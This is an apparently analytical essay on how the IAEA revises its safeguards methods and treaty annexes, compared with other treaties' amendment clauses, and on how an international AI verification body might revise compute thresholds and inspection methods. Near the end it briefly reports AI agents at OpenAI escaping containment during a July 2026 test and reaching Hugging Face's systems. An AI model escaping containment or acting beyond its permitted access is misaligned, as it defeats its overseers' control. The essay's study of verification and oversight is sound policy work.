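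When the Board debates a plan and takes note of it without blocking it, the Director General can reasonably go ahead, because a majority could have stopped him. Taking note does not authorise the method, and members remain free to return to the subject, but they can no longer argue that nobody told them. Critics can fairly object that silence at the Board is poor evidence of agreement. A government that expects to lose may let a report pass to avoid standing alone, and most states with safeguards agreements are not among the Board's 35 members.

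A state that thinks the Secretariat has exceeded its powers under their agreement has other remedies. The state can ask the Board to consider the question, and can take part in the discussion. If that fails, either side can usually take the dispute to a tribunal of three arbitrators, whose decision binds both. Board findings that the agency cannot verify a state's nuclear material cannot go to arbitration. In the disputes over Code 3.1 and the State-Level Concept, governments pressed their case in the Board and the General Conference instead.

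### The case for leaving methods to the Secretariat

Specialists should judge whether a technique works, because showing that a swipe sample reveals enrichment takes field trials rather than a vote among diplomats. Governments have their own experts, some of whom have a formal role through SAGSI, but that does not require the Board to approve each technique.

Speed is another reason to let the Secretariat act alone. It can introduce a method as soon as the method is ready, whereas a new treaty text takes years to negotiate and ratify, and a government with a secret programme can use those years to advance it.

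If the Board had to approve detailed inspection plans, governments under inspection would see them, because some of those governments sit on the Board. Suppose a state needs three weeks to remove fuel, misuse it and put it back, and inspectors visit in four weeks of the year. If the state knows the dates and they are well spread out, it can always choose a gap. If inspectors pick the four weeks at random and keep them secret, there is a 22 per cent chance that at least one visit will fall within the state's three weeks. The agency gains this deterrent without making extra visits. In 2013 it was already making more use of unannounced and random inspections.

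The Board's custom of deciding without a vote gives inspected countries a further advantage, because a few of them can delay a method that most members support. Voting could prevent this, but a method that passed by 18 votes to 17 would probably face resistance from many of the countries where inspectors had to use it.

### The case for asking the Board

The argument from consent is that a government agreed to a particular burden, which new methods can change. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) conclude that the changes since 1991 greatly affected the work of national nuclear regulators as well as the Secretariat. The clause on technological developments partly meets this objection, because states accepted that methods would improve. The clause is a weaker reply when a change alters what a company must report, as with uranium concentrate, or which countries are inspected more than others.

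Equal treatment is also easier to defend if the rules are general and all members have seen them. At the Carnegie conference, Khlopkov accepted that a country with enrichment or reprocessing should get more attention, but he wanted every government to know from the start what it had to do. The Board could approve such rules without seeing inspection dates. Its approval wouldn't guarantee fairness, because governors have allies and rivals too, but it would give a state a common standard to cite in a complaint.

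The Board is also the only body with direct authority over the Director General, and it cannot correct decisions it does not know about. Andreas Persbo, then director of VERTIC, complained in 2015 that the agency had become steadily less open over the ten years he had attended its conferences, and he wanted it to publish the full annual safeguards report. Rockwood agreed and said the Secretariat had proposed this to the Board many times, so the governors who demand more information from the staff have also kept some of it from the public.

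The most practical reason to involve governments is that the Secretariat needs their cooperation. A state that feels the Secretariat has bypassed it can object to inspectors, argue over where to put a camera and answer questions slowly, often without breaking its agreement. This is a stronger argument for early consultation, which Rockwood recommended, than for formal approval. The Part 1 measures went ahead without formal approval.

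The Secretariat has a stronger case for acting alone on techniques that inspectors use in places already open to them. The Board should have more say over general policies that change how the agency divides its effort among states, such as the State-Level Concept, because these involve fairness as well as technical skill. But the Secretariat had good reason not to ask for approval in 2013 or 2014. If the Board had refused or deadlocked, opponents could have cited the result as a prohibition on something the agency believed it already had the authority to do.

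### Nine changes compared

The time in the table runs from the first formal paper on a change until the Board acted on it. For Committee 25, it runs from when the committee was created until it failed to agree.

| Change | Type | Who decided | Time | Legal strength | Later challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special inspections, 1992 | Existing right confirmed | Board reaffirmed | 3 months | Part of every comprehensive agreement | North Korea refused in 1993 |
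| Early design information, 1992 | Earlier reporting | Board approved; each state then agreed | 3 months | Binding through Subsidiary Arrangements | Iran stopped in 2007 and 2021 |
| Trade reporting scheme, 1993 | New voluntary reports | Board approved | 13 months | Not binding | No major dispute |
| Part 1 measures, 1995 | New methods under existing agreements | Director General; Board took note | 1 month | Rests on existing agreements | Slow replies from states |
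| Model Additional Protocol, 1997 | New duties and access | Board approved; each state decides whether to join | 24 months | Binding where in force | Brazil, Egypt and others refuse |
| Integrated safeguards, 2002 | Fewer routine inspections | Secretariat; Board took note | About 2 years | Rests on existing agreements and protocols | Little before 2012 |
| Small quantities protocols, 2005 | Suspended duties restored | Board approved; each state accepts by letter | 4 months | Binding on states that accept | 13 states still had the old text in 2025 |
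| Committee 25, 2005–07 | Search for further reforms | Board committee | 20 months, no result | None | None |
| State-Level Concept | New way of planning inspections | Secretariat; Board took note in 2013 and 2014 | 8 years to the first decision | No new rights | Russia and others, 2012–14 and 2018 |

The Part 1 measures and the Additional Protocol are the closest comparison, because the Secretariat presented both sets of measures in the same paper in May 1995. The Part 1 measures took one month, and the Additional Protocol took two years. But the Secretariat had put the measures with the clearest legal basis in Part 1, so the difference in time reflects how difficult the subjects were as well as how the Board handled them.

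Even when the Board decided quickly, states were sometimes slow to accept its decisions. Iran took 11 years to accept the rule on design information, and some states had still not accepted the new small quantities protocol after 20 years. By contrast, the agency began using integrated safeguards in 2001, a year before the Board took note of the framework, though it had sent the Board papers on the subject in 2000.

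Disputes do not depend predictably on whether the Board expressly approved a measure or only took note of it. The Board expressly approved the early submission of design information, but Iran later abandoned it. The Board only took note of the Part 1 measures and integrated safeguards, and neither met sustained opposition in its first years. Rockwood complained that even the right to look for undeclared material, which the Board had confirmed, had come into question again. Express approval might have made the State-Level Concept easier to defend, but these cases give little reason to think it would have prevented the dispute.

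Communication may have mattered more. A history from the VCDNP (2020) contrasts the calm revision of small quantities protocols with the tension over the State-Level Concept, though the two changes affected very different countries.

Nine cases are too few for a general rule, and they are not independent. In two pairs, both cases came from the same paper, and five of the nine followed within six years of the discoveries in Iraq, when governments were unusually willing to accept reform. The table also leaves out changes that never reached the Board as a separate decision, such as the policy papers on uranium concentrate, so it probably understates how often the Secretariat has changed its methods without a dispute.

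## Treaty clauses that let technical rules change without ratification

Article 16 of the Additional Protocol lets the Board, on the advice of a working group of experts, amend the protocol's two annexes for every state at once. The annexes list the manufacturing activities and the exports that a state must report. An amendment takes effect four months after the Board adopts it, and no parliament has to ratify it. At the end of 2025, a single Board decision could have changed the reporting duties of 138 states with comprehensive agreements.

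### How Committee 24 wrote the clause

Under the Secretariat's first draft, officials would have identified additions to the list of activities, and the additions would have taken effect as soon as the Board approved them. A later draft required a two-thirds majority of the Board members voting. Most delegations accepted that the lists would need updating, but many did not want 35 governments to decide for everyone. Rosenthal and colleagues record three proposals for limiting the Board's power:

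- Spain, Mexico, Brazil and Turkey wanted the General Conference to approve each change as well. Spain and Mexico did not always have a seat on the Board, and thought parliaments might resent decisions made in their country's absence.
- Egypt, Syria, Germany and the Czech Republic wanted each state to approve any change that would apply to it.
- Finland wanted changes to take effect after 90 days, except in states that notified the agency that they would not apply all or part of them.

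The Secretariat replied that technical agreements increasingly allowed changes without each party's consent because national approval was so cumbersome. A German working paper asked for national approval, but Germany's delegate told the committee that separate approvals would be slow and would leave states with different lists. Finland's opt-out would also have left states with different lists, making export reports harder to compare.

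Belgium, which had refused to let the Board decide alone, suggested the compromise in October 1996. The Board would first hear from a group of experts open to every IAEA member. Spain and Japan supported the idea but still wanted the General Conference to confirm the result, and Austria wanted the Director General to choose the experts. The negotiating committee accepted neither proposal. According to Mayhew, some governments also wanted to limit the group to states with protocols, but the committee decided against it. At Germany's request, the committee lengthened the delay before a change took effect from three months to four.

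The committee dropped the two-thirds rule because it did not want to interfere with the Board's normal procedures. When the Board approved the protocol in 1997, it agreed that the expert groups would follow the Board's established practice. *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol* (Goodman and Stern, 2023), by a US State Department official and a Brookhaven researcher, takes this to mean that the experts would normally decide by consensus. Egypt or Brazil could therefore hold up a change that would not bind them, since neither has a protocol.

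The clause also helped end the argument over whether to list tritium. The chairman proposed adopting only the items everyone accepted and noted that the Board could add others later.

### A clause that nobody has used

The Board has never added tritium or any other item to either annex. By May 2023, neither a state nor the Secretariat had formally proposed an amendment to either one. Sevini, Rockwood and colleagues write in *Considerations of the Model Additional Protocol Annexes* (2023) that the nearest attempt came in 2006, when the Secretariat unsuccessfully suggested that Committee 25 ask the Board to set up the expert group.

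Meanwhile, the Nuclear Suppliers Group kept revising its "Trigger List", the list of nuclear equipment and materials that Annex II copied. Annex II matches the version of October 1995. (Goodman and Stern date the source to April 1994, but they also record that the Board updated its own list in March 1996 to follow the 1995 version.) Sevini and colleagues identify ten later additions that Annex II lacks:

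| Year | Added to the suppliers' list |
|---|---|
| 1997 | Reactor internals; heat exchangers; neutron detectors; complete systems for upgrading heavy water |
| 2000 | Systems for converting uranium dioxide to uranium tetrachloride |
| 2007 | Special shut-off and control valves for enrichment plants |
| 2013 | External thermal shields for reactors; neutron measurement systems for reprocessing plants; stations that solidify or liquefy uranium gas; ammonia converters for making heavy water |

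The group updated the list again in July 2023, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Part 1 & 2 Control Lists Updated* (2023).

Some of these items are parts for plants whose main equipment is already on Annex II, so the agency would probably still learn about a large sale. The missing entry for uranium tetrachloride is more serious because it is the feed for electromagnetic enrichment, one of the methods Iraq used. Annex II covers much of the enrichment equipment but not the systems that make the feed.

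If trade records show that a state exported a listed item without reporting it, the agency can ask the state to explain the discrepancy. States have no duty to report exports of items that are not on the list, so a missing report for one of those items is not a sign of concealment.

Copying the suppliers' current list would leave some problems unsolved. Mayhew examined 38 technologies and described 12 gaps in the annexes. Some concern activities rather than exports, such as using accelerators that could produce nuclear material. One entry in Annex II defines reactor coolant pumps by an American engineering standard that has since changed, so states may report too many pumps or too few. Mayhew also thinks experts might remove nuclear-grade graphite, which has become much easier to obtain. The clause does not prevent the Board from adding dual-use goods, since the committee rejected a title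 that would have limited Annex II to equipment made specially for nuclear use.

### Why the suppliers' list changes and the annexes do not

The need for consensus cannot be the whole explanation, because the Nuclear Suppliers Group has 48 members and also decides by consensus, yet it still amends its control lists. According to the group's description of its procedures in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), it reviewed all its lists between 2010 and 2013, agreed on 54 amendments, and then set up a permanent group of technical experts to keep the lists current. These experts draft new entries and discuss removing goods that have become too common to control, according to VCDNP's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025). Governments decide on the changes at a yearly meeting.

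The IAEA has no permanent expert group for the annexes and no set date for reviewing them. Sevini and colleagues report that the Secretariat and the member states would each prefer the other to act first. The suppliers' guidelines are not legally binding, so each government can put a change into national law at its own pace. But an amendment to the annexes would bind states after four months, and some may resist because they would have to change their laws.

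Many IAEA members also distrust the suppliers' list because they had no part in writing it. In 1993 the Group of 77 refused to let the suppliers' changes apply automatically to the voluntary reporting scheme. Mayhew correctly answers that Annex II now belongs to the IAEA, whose Board can depart from the suppliers' list by adding or omitting items. But governments outside the suppliers' group may still suspect that an update is a way of extending the group's rules to them.

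The Board can update the voluntary scheme's list quickly. In December 1994 it approved an update that the Secretariat had proposed in October, and in March 1996 it approved another proposed that February. The Secretariat has proposed no more since the protocol's adoption. Goodman and Stern suggest updating this list first, as a step towards amending Annex II. Doing so would give governments practice with the new entries, but probably little new information. For 2022, the agency reported that 35 states and the European Union had committed themselves to the scheme, but few had sent reports.

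Sevini and colleagues would start with informal talks between the Secretariat and a small group of countries, mainly those that hold the technology, then widen the discussion and ask the Board to create the formal expert group near the end. This order would reduce the risk of another Committee 25, which had no agreed proposal to work on. But if the technology holders draft the proposal, other governments may again complain that exporters wrote the rules. Waiting is also risky, according to Mayhew, because the longer the clause goes unused, the more political it will seem to invoke it.

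### Three clauses that governments have used

Other treaties also let governments update technical rules without ratification. The table compares Article 16 with the clauses in the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS):

| Treaty | Who can block a change | Who is bound | What the clause cannot change | Delay before a change takes effect |
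|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol | In practice, a few determined IAEA members | All states with a protocol based on the full model | Anything outside the two annexes | 4 months after adoption |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | More than a third of the parties voting | All parties | The main articles, and the rules on challenge inspections | Normally 180 days after notice of approval |
| Montreal Protocol | More than a third of the parties voting, or half of either the developing or the developed countries voting | All parties that have accepted controls on the substance | The range of substances under control | 6 months after formal notice |
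| SOLAS | More than a third of the parties, or parties with half the world's merchant tonnage | All parties except those that object | The main articles and the first chapter of technical rules | At least 18 months |

Germany told Committee 24 that it preferred Belgium's idea to the Chemical Weapons Convention's procedure, which it considered very complicated. Under that procedure, any party can propose changes to the convention's lists of chemicals, called schedules, or administrative or technical changes to most other rules in the annexes. The 41-member Executive Council has 90 days to recommend acceptance or rejection, and its recommendation stands if no party objects within a further 90 days. A single objection sends the proposal to the conference of all parties, which can decide by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus. One country can therefore delay such a change but not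 veto it, whereas a single negative vote defeats a full amendment.

In March 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal with a Novichok nerve agent. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The Chemical Weapons Convention already banned the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, but Novichok agents were not on Schedule 1, the list with the strictest rules on production and declaration. In October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of these agents to the list, and the convention's Executive Council recommended the change in January 2019.

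Russia made a rival proposal to cover additional chemicals. In November 2019 the conference adopted the Western proposal and a revised version of the Russian one by consensus, and the changes took effect on 7 June 2020. The process took almost 20 months, compared with about a year for the fastest route under the clause. Although the clause was meant for technical questions, governments reached agreement partly by accepting entries from both sides.

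The parties to the Montreal Protocol can use "adjustments" to tighten the timetable for phasing out a substance that the treaty already controls. They must receive a proposal at least six months before the meeting that decides on it. If they cannot reach consensus, they can adopt it with a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the developed ones. This rule stops either group from imposing a tighter timetable on the other.

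In September 2007 the parties to the Montreal Protocol sped up the phase-out of HCFCs, gases used mainly in refrigeration and foam. Developing countries agreed to freeze their use in 2013 instead of 2016, and to end nearly all of it by 2030 instead of 2040. In return the parties promised "stable and sufficient" money from the treaty's fund to cover the agreed extra costs. The new timetable took effect in May 2008. When governments wanted to control HFCs, a different family of gases, they had to negotiate the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

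The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, updates technical rules in its conventions through "tacit acceptance", under which silence counts as consent. It adopted this method because amendments to the 1960 version of SOLAS, the convention on safety at sea, needed express acceptance by two thirds of the parties, and none of the six sets adopted between 1966 and 1973 gained enough acceptances to take effect. Under the 1974 version, a technical amendment adopted by two thirds of the governments voting takes effect on a fixed date unless enough parties object.

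After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments used this procedure to require security plans for ships and ports. They adopted the rules in December 2002, effective July 2004. A party that objects in time is not bound, which is close to what Finland wanted for the Additional Protocol. But a ship from a country that objected must still meet the rules to trade with ports that enforce them. A country that opted out of reporting nuclear exports would face no comparable pressure from its customers.

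The IMO also adopts rules by majority vote when governments disagree. In 2011, members voted 49 to 5 for energy efficiency rules under a separate convention on pollution from ships, over the objections of China, Brazil and Saudi Arabia. The rules took effect in January 2013.

Article 16 has the shortest delay of the four clauses, and it gives states no right to object or opt out once the Board has decided. Yet it is the only one governments have never used. The Montreal Protocol requires its parties to assess its controls at least every four years, and the IMO's committees meet regularly to consider amendments, so proposals under both have a regular place on the agenda. The other three treaties also let a large majority act if consensus fails. The Board could vote too, but it seldom does so on general rules.

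Governments can still use such a clause after a long period without changes. The chemical schedules stayed the same for 22 years after the convention entered into force, until the Salisbury attack gave governments a reason to change them and showed which chemicals to add. The Khan affair gave the IAEA's members a similar reason to review the protocol's lists, but they left the question to Committee 25, along with the rest of the safeguards system.

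## How an AI verification body could be empowered to revise its methods

As of late November 2026, no international body had the power to inspect AI developers and check whether states were keeping an agreement. Governments that want such a body can still decide from the start how it may change its methods. The IAEA's members argued over that question after their system was running.

The United States and China have so far set up only a dialogue, which they agreed to in September, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and to warn each other of serious incidents through a direct channel, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Neither arrangement involves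 inspectors. Bessent also said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this.

Other forums are no closer to verification. The UN General Assembly planned an informal meeting on AI for 15 December and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for May 2027, but governments had not settled who would enforce any rules, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. China has promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization, which held its first summit in Beijing. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* mainly covers ethics, shared expertise and fair access to AI. Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation"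 of superintelligence, so the detailed plans for an inspectorate come from researchers, not governments.

### What the proposals say about changing the rules

Researchers have written more about detecting violations than about who may change the rules. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of verification and consider how inspectors should handle ambiguous findings. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, survey the available techniques, assuming that governments strongly want to cooperate. A group at the Oxford Martin School published another long study of verification in July 2025. But *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) and *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) both list a future institution's powers and decision rules as subjects for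 further research.

The fullest proposal is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. The treaty would limit the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Smaller runs would need no approval. Any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor.

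A Coalition Technical Body would do the work of the IAEA's Secretariat. An Executive Council, consisting at first of only the United States and China, would supervise it. The draft gives them these powers to change the rules:

| Subject | Who can change it | Limit on the power |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of monitoring chips | Technical Body | Either Council member can veto |
| Training limits, size of unmonitored chip groups, boundaries of banned research | Technical Body; in urgent cases its Director-General, immediately | Either member can veto; urgent changes lapse after 30 days without Council approval |
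| Number of challenge inspections, now 20 a year in each country | Executive Council | Both members must agree |
| Articles of the treaty | Executive Council | Both members must agree; other parties can only make recommendations |

The Technical Body would have more freedom than the IAEA's staff ever had. It could choose among inspectors, cameras, power measurements, devices built into chips and reruns of declared work, and add new methods later. If it decided that its methods could not rule out banned training at a facility, the operator would have to switch the chips off. This would give companies a strong reason to accept a better method quickly. The same rule would let officials close a data centre by finding their own methods inadequate, so its owner would need a fast way to appeal.

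The emergency power may provide only temporary protection. Suppose researchers publish a technique that cuts the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, had this effect. The Director-General could lower the ban's threshold from 10²⁴ to about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP the same day. If either China or the United States withheld approval, the old threshold would return a month later, although developers everywhere would still have the technique.

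The Council must also agree unanimously to every challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at 24 hours' notice. The United States and China could therefore each block an inspection of their own territory. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having both countries run separate verification with their own intelligence services, but these services cannot demand entry to a building.

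The European Union already has the legal power to change a compute threshold. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and therefore to pose a systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission must amend this figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as improvements in algorithms or hardware. It does so by delegated act, a rule it can adopt without new legislation. Under Article 97, the European Parliament or the Council of the EU can block the change within three months, and either can extend that period by another three.

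The Act also has ways to correct the threshold's mistakes in individual cases. A company can contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities do not pose a systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Both provisions are useful because the threshold can be too low for some models and too high for others. A commentator quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons said that many models probably exceed it, while the Chinese company DeepSeek reached the frontier with less computation. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek's R1 model at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half the European threshold.

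Guidance can change even faster. In 2025 the Commission consulted the public on a working paper that used 10²² FLOP as a sign that a model counts as general-purpose. Its final guidelines, published that July, raised the figure to 10²³. The law firm Orrick, which compared the two texts in *EU Commission* (2025), expects the guidelines to keep changing with the technology.

An international body could copy the EU's presumption and power to designate, but the EU also has a parliament that can object and courts that can settle disputes. In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the European Commission explains that its threshold should single out the most advanced models, which could justify raising it as developers spend more on training. By contrast, a treaty meant to keep a dangerous capability out of reach would have to lower its limit as algorithms improve. A clause that permits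 revision "in light of technological developments" would therefore support arguments for both raising and lowering the limit unless the treaty also stated the limit's purpose.

### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

Suppose the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold every year. A limit that nobody revises is then three times too generous after one year and nine times too generous after two. In general, if the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, the limit is out by a factor of rᵗ after t years:

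| Time without a revision | Threefold fall each year | Sixfold fall each year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 4 months | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 1 year | 3 | 6 |
| 3 years | 27 | 216 |
| 6 years | 729 | 46,656 |

A change to the Additional Protocol's annexes takes effect after four months. The MIRI draft schedules review conferences every three years, and the IAEA took roughly six years to get from the discoveries in Iraq to the Model Additional Protocol. A four-month delay would do little harm at either rate, but after six years the original limit would have almost no connection with the capability it was meant to prevent.

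If the compute needed to train a given model falls threefold each year, a developer who stayed just under 10²⁴ FLOP could after three years build a model that would have needed 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start. To keep the original standard, the Technical Body would have to lower the ban's threshold to about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP. After 4.2 years, a run of 10²² FLOP, small enough to need no approval, could match one that the treaty originally banned. If the compute needed falls sixfold each year, that would happen after 2.6 years. Scher and colleagues calculate that a group of 16 H100s, which the treaty lets people own without monitoring, could complete a run of 10²² FLOP in about a week.

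The Technical Body could also reduce the number of chips that people may own without monitoring. But if it did so at the same rate, the allowance would shrink from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years if it fell threefold a year, or a year and a half if it fell sixfold. The limit would soon reach ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt anyone could monitor and think nobody should. Their treaty therefore also restricts research into better algorithms. The thresholds would last longer if these restrictions worked, but if they failed, faster revision would only postpone the problem.

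The threefold figure comes from Ho and colleagues, who studied language models released up to 2023. They estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of five to 14 months. At those rates, the computation needed would fall by a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3 each year, so the sixfold case lies just above the range. A threshold left unchanged for three years would be off by a factor of about six at the low end and nearly 150 at the high end. A body that set its review dates by the central estimate could easily be wrong about how much had changed between meetings.

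Earlier proposals also relied on regular revision. *Taking control* (2023) proposed an international organisation that would set and update the limit, starting at 10²⁴ FLOP. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would have governments meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. The MIRI draft appeared 25 months after *Taking control* but has the same initial limit. If the compute needed to reach a given capability fell threefold a year over that period, the limit had become about ten times more permissive.

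Governments could instead write a falling limit into the treaty, for example one that drops threefold every year unless the body decides otherwise. If the limit needed to fall sixfold a year, it would be eight times too generous after three years, compared with 216 times for a fixed limit. If it needed to fall only twofold a year, it would be 3.4 times too strict after three years, and developers would lose permission for work that the original standard allowed. The main advantage is that a government would have to win a vote to stop the limit from falling, whereas under an ordinary revision clause it could keep the limit unchanged just by preventing a vote.

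### Three kinds of change

An AI inspectorate would need different procedures for different changes, because a new sensor in a data centre affects states much less than a right to enter new buildings. The following division would let the staff act quickly where the question is technical and keep governments in control of access:

| Kind of change | Example | Who would decide | When it would apply |
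|---|---|---|---|
| How inspectors measure something | A new way to tell training from ordinary use of a model | Staff, after consultation; the governing council could reverse it | Within about 30 days |
| What is on a list, or where a threshold lies | Lowering a training limit | The council by a large majority, on the advice of permanent experts | After about four months, or at once for a limited time in an emergency |
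| Where inspectors may go | Entry to undeclared buildings | Each state, by accepting an amendment or a further agreement | When the state accepts |

The second procedure is modeled on the chemical weapons, ozone and shipping treaties, under which one objecting state normally cannot stop a technical change for everyone. This procedure would need a council with more than two members.

Changing how compute is counted can have the same effect as changing the limit. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10²³ FLOP to train a model and another 4 × 10²³ to generate the training data with an older model. If inspectors count only the training, the company stays below a limit of 10²⁴. If they start counting the data generation too, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁴ and the project is illegal under the same limit. The IAEA's policy papers on uranium concentrate had a similar effect. An AI treaty could require the slower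 procedure whenever a new counting rule would move more than, say, 5 per cent of declared projects across a limit. Staff would first have to test each rule on past declarations, which would take time and require good records.

Lowering a threshold can also subject new places to inspection. If the Technical Body lowered the limit on unmonitored chips from 16 H100s to eight, a university laboratory with 12 would have to declare its computers or move them to a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues mention this reduction and would leave the decision to the Technical Body. A treaty could set a floor, such as four H100s, and require each state's consent to anything lower. Governments would then know the greatest intrusion they were accepting, but if efficiency improved faster than expected, the Technical Body would reach the floor and have to negotiate any further reduction.

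States will probably insist that wider access require their consent, whatever else they delegate. In November 2026 the IAEA's Board approved a safeguards text for a planned US-Saudi nuclear deal. The text lets inspectors visit any place on a covered site at short notice, sometimes two hours, but gives them no access to undeclared sites, according to *UN nuclear watchdog chief*, a Reuters report in The Times of Israel. Nearly 30 years after the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a government could still negotiate a narrower arrangement. An AI verification body that had to seek wider access later could wait just as long, so its founding treaty should include challenge inspections, even if governments expect to use them rarely.

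### Safeguards against the complaints made in Vienna

Published criteria would help a government check whether the verification body was treating it like other countries. The body could publish the factors that determine how closely it monitors each data centre, such as the number of chips, their connections and whether developers have used them for large training runs. The MIRI draft lets the Technical Body vary its methods according to such factors but doesn't require it to publish how it weighs them. Scher and colleagues recognise that unequal methods could weaken support for the agreement. But with published criteria, a cheating developer could arrange its equipment to look less important. The body would therefore have to keep inspection dates and detection limits secret, and governments would have to trust it on those points.

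Consultation before a method comes into use can catch mistakes that officials would miss. In June 2026 a US government directive required Anthropic, an American AI company, to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. According to Biometric Update, Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days. Engineers could have pointed out this problem in an afternoon of consultation. Two months of consultation on a threshold would make it 1.2 times as generous if the requirement fell threefold a year, or 1.35 times if it fell sixfold. That small loosening is worth accepting for a method that works, though advance notice would also give a cheating developer two months to prepare. The body could use an urgent method first and consult afterwards, provided the method expired unless the council confirmed it.

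Equal obligations for the leading states would be more valuable than they were in nuclear safeguards, because American and Chinese data centres would be the most important places to inspect under a treaty limiting advanced AI. The MIRI draft applies the same training limits to every party, but it gives foreign inspectors less physical access to facilities that are sensitive for national security, and the United States and China would probably have many of these. To keep this from becoming a large exception, governments could let a state restrict how inspectors examine a site, as long as they can still determine that no banned training is taking place there. States would lose some secrecy, since even power and network measurements can reveal something about military work, and some governments might refuse to join on those terms.

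The treaty would also need rules on intelligence. It could let inspectors use a tip from any government to decide where to look, but require evidence from a visit, a company record or a second independent source before the body finds a violation. This would address Russia's complaint about unverified allegations without forcing governments to reveal their sources. But a state might avoid a finding by refusing access, so the body would need the power to report the refusal itself as a breach.

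The MIRI draft is inconsistent about confidential sources. The Technical Body must protect whistleblowers' identities, but it must also give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. If an engineer in either country reported a secret government project, the report could therefore reach the government running it. A rule that kept the source's identity from every government would reduce the danger to the engineer, but both Council members would be less able to judge the report for themselves.

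Scheduled reviews would keep the rules from becoming outdated just because no government wanted to raise the subject. The MIRI draft requires a review conference every three years and suggests that the interval may need to be shorter. A yearly review of thresholds would fit the arithmetic better, and the Technical Body could prepare for it by testing models trained within the limits, which the draft already allows. Frequent reviews would cost money and give dissatisfied governments regular chances to reopen old bargains. Limiting the yearly meeting to thresholds and lists, and leaving wider questions to a less frequent conference, would reduce that risk.

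### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Nuclear accountancy works because when a state removes plutonium from a store, less remains. A thief who copies a trained model's file leaves the original in place, so even a perfect inventory would show nothing missing. Copying also makes delays in revising verification methods more harmful. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and had released many of them for anyone to download. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can recall the released models, and settle for limiting how much more developers train them.

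Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru, a Russian news site, in October 2026 that an AI counterpart to the IAEA was unlikely because the technology had spread. His objection is strong for finished models but weaker for the chips that developers need to train large new ones. Inspectors can count chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced ones. A body that tracked chips would resemble the IAEA more than one that tracked models, but it would lose much of its value if developers learned to do the same work with far fewer chips.

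AI also has no agreed equivalent of the IAEA's significant quantity. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays roughly constant, while the training compute needed for a given AI capability falls about threefold every year. Compute is easier to measure than danger, but it leaves out much of what makes a system dangerous, including the tools and network access its operators give it. During a test in July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped containment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Checking compliance with a limit on training would not have shown inspectors whether the test environment was secure. An AI verification body might therefore have to change what it measures as well as the thresholds it sets, which would make it harder to define in advance how far its staff could go in revising its methods.

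Most of the work inspectors would examine takes place in a few private companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading developers employ roughly 5,000 researchers in total. Having so few companies makes consultation easier, because officials could meet with all the main ones together. But a rule written in general terms may affect only one company, and its government could see the change as an attack on a national champion. The companies also know their own systems better than any inspector does, so without their advice the body might choose methods that did not work. But if it relied on that advice, the companies could steer it away from methods they found inconvenient.

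The greatest difference from the IAEA may be the small number of leading states. Scher and colleagues compare their Executive Council to the IAEA's Board, but the Board can outvote a government that refuses to compromise, whereas either member of a two-state council could block any change. In a crisis that frightened them both, the two could agree very quickly because they would not have to persuade dozens of other governments. When they disagreed, no other state could break the tie. A dissatisfied member could leave with 12 months' notice or take what the draft calls "protective actions", which include military attacks on AI hardware. Adding more countries to the council and allowing votes would provide other ways to settle disagreements, but only if the United States and China were prepared to lose some votes.
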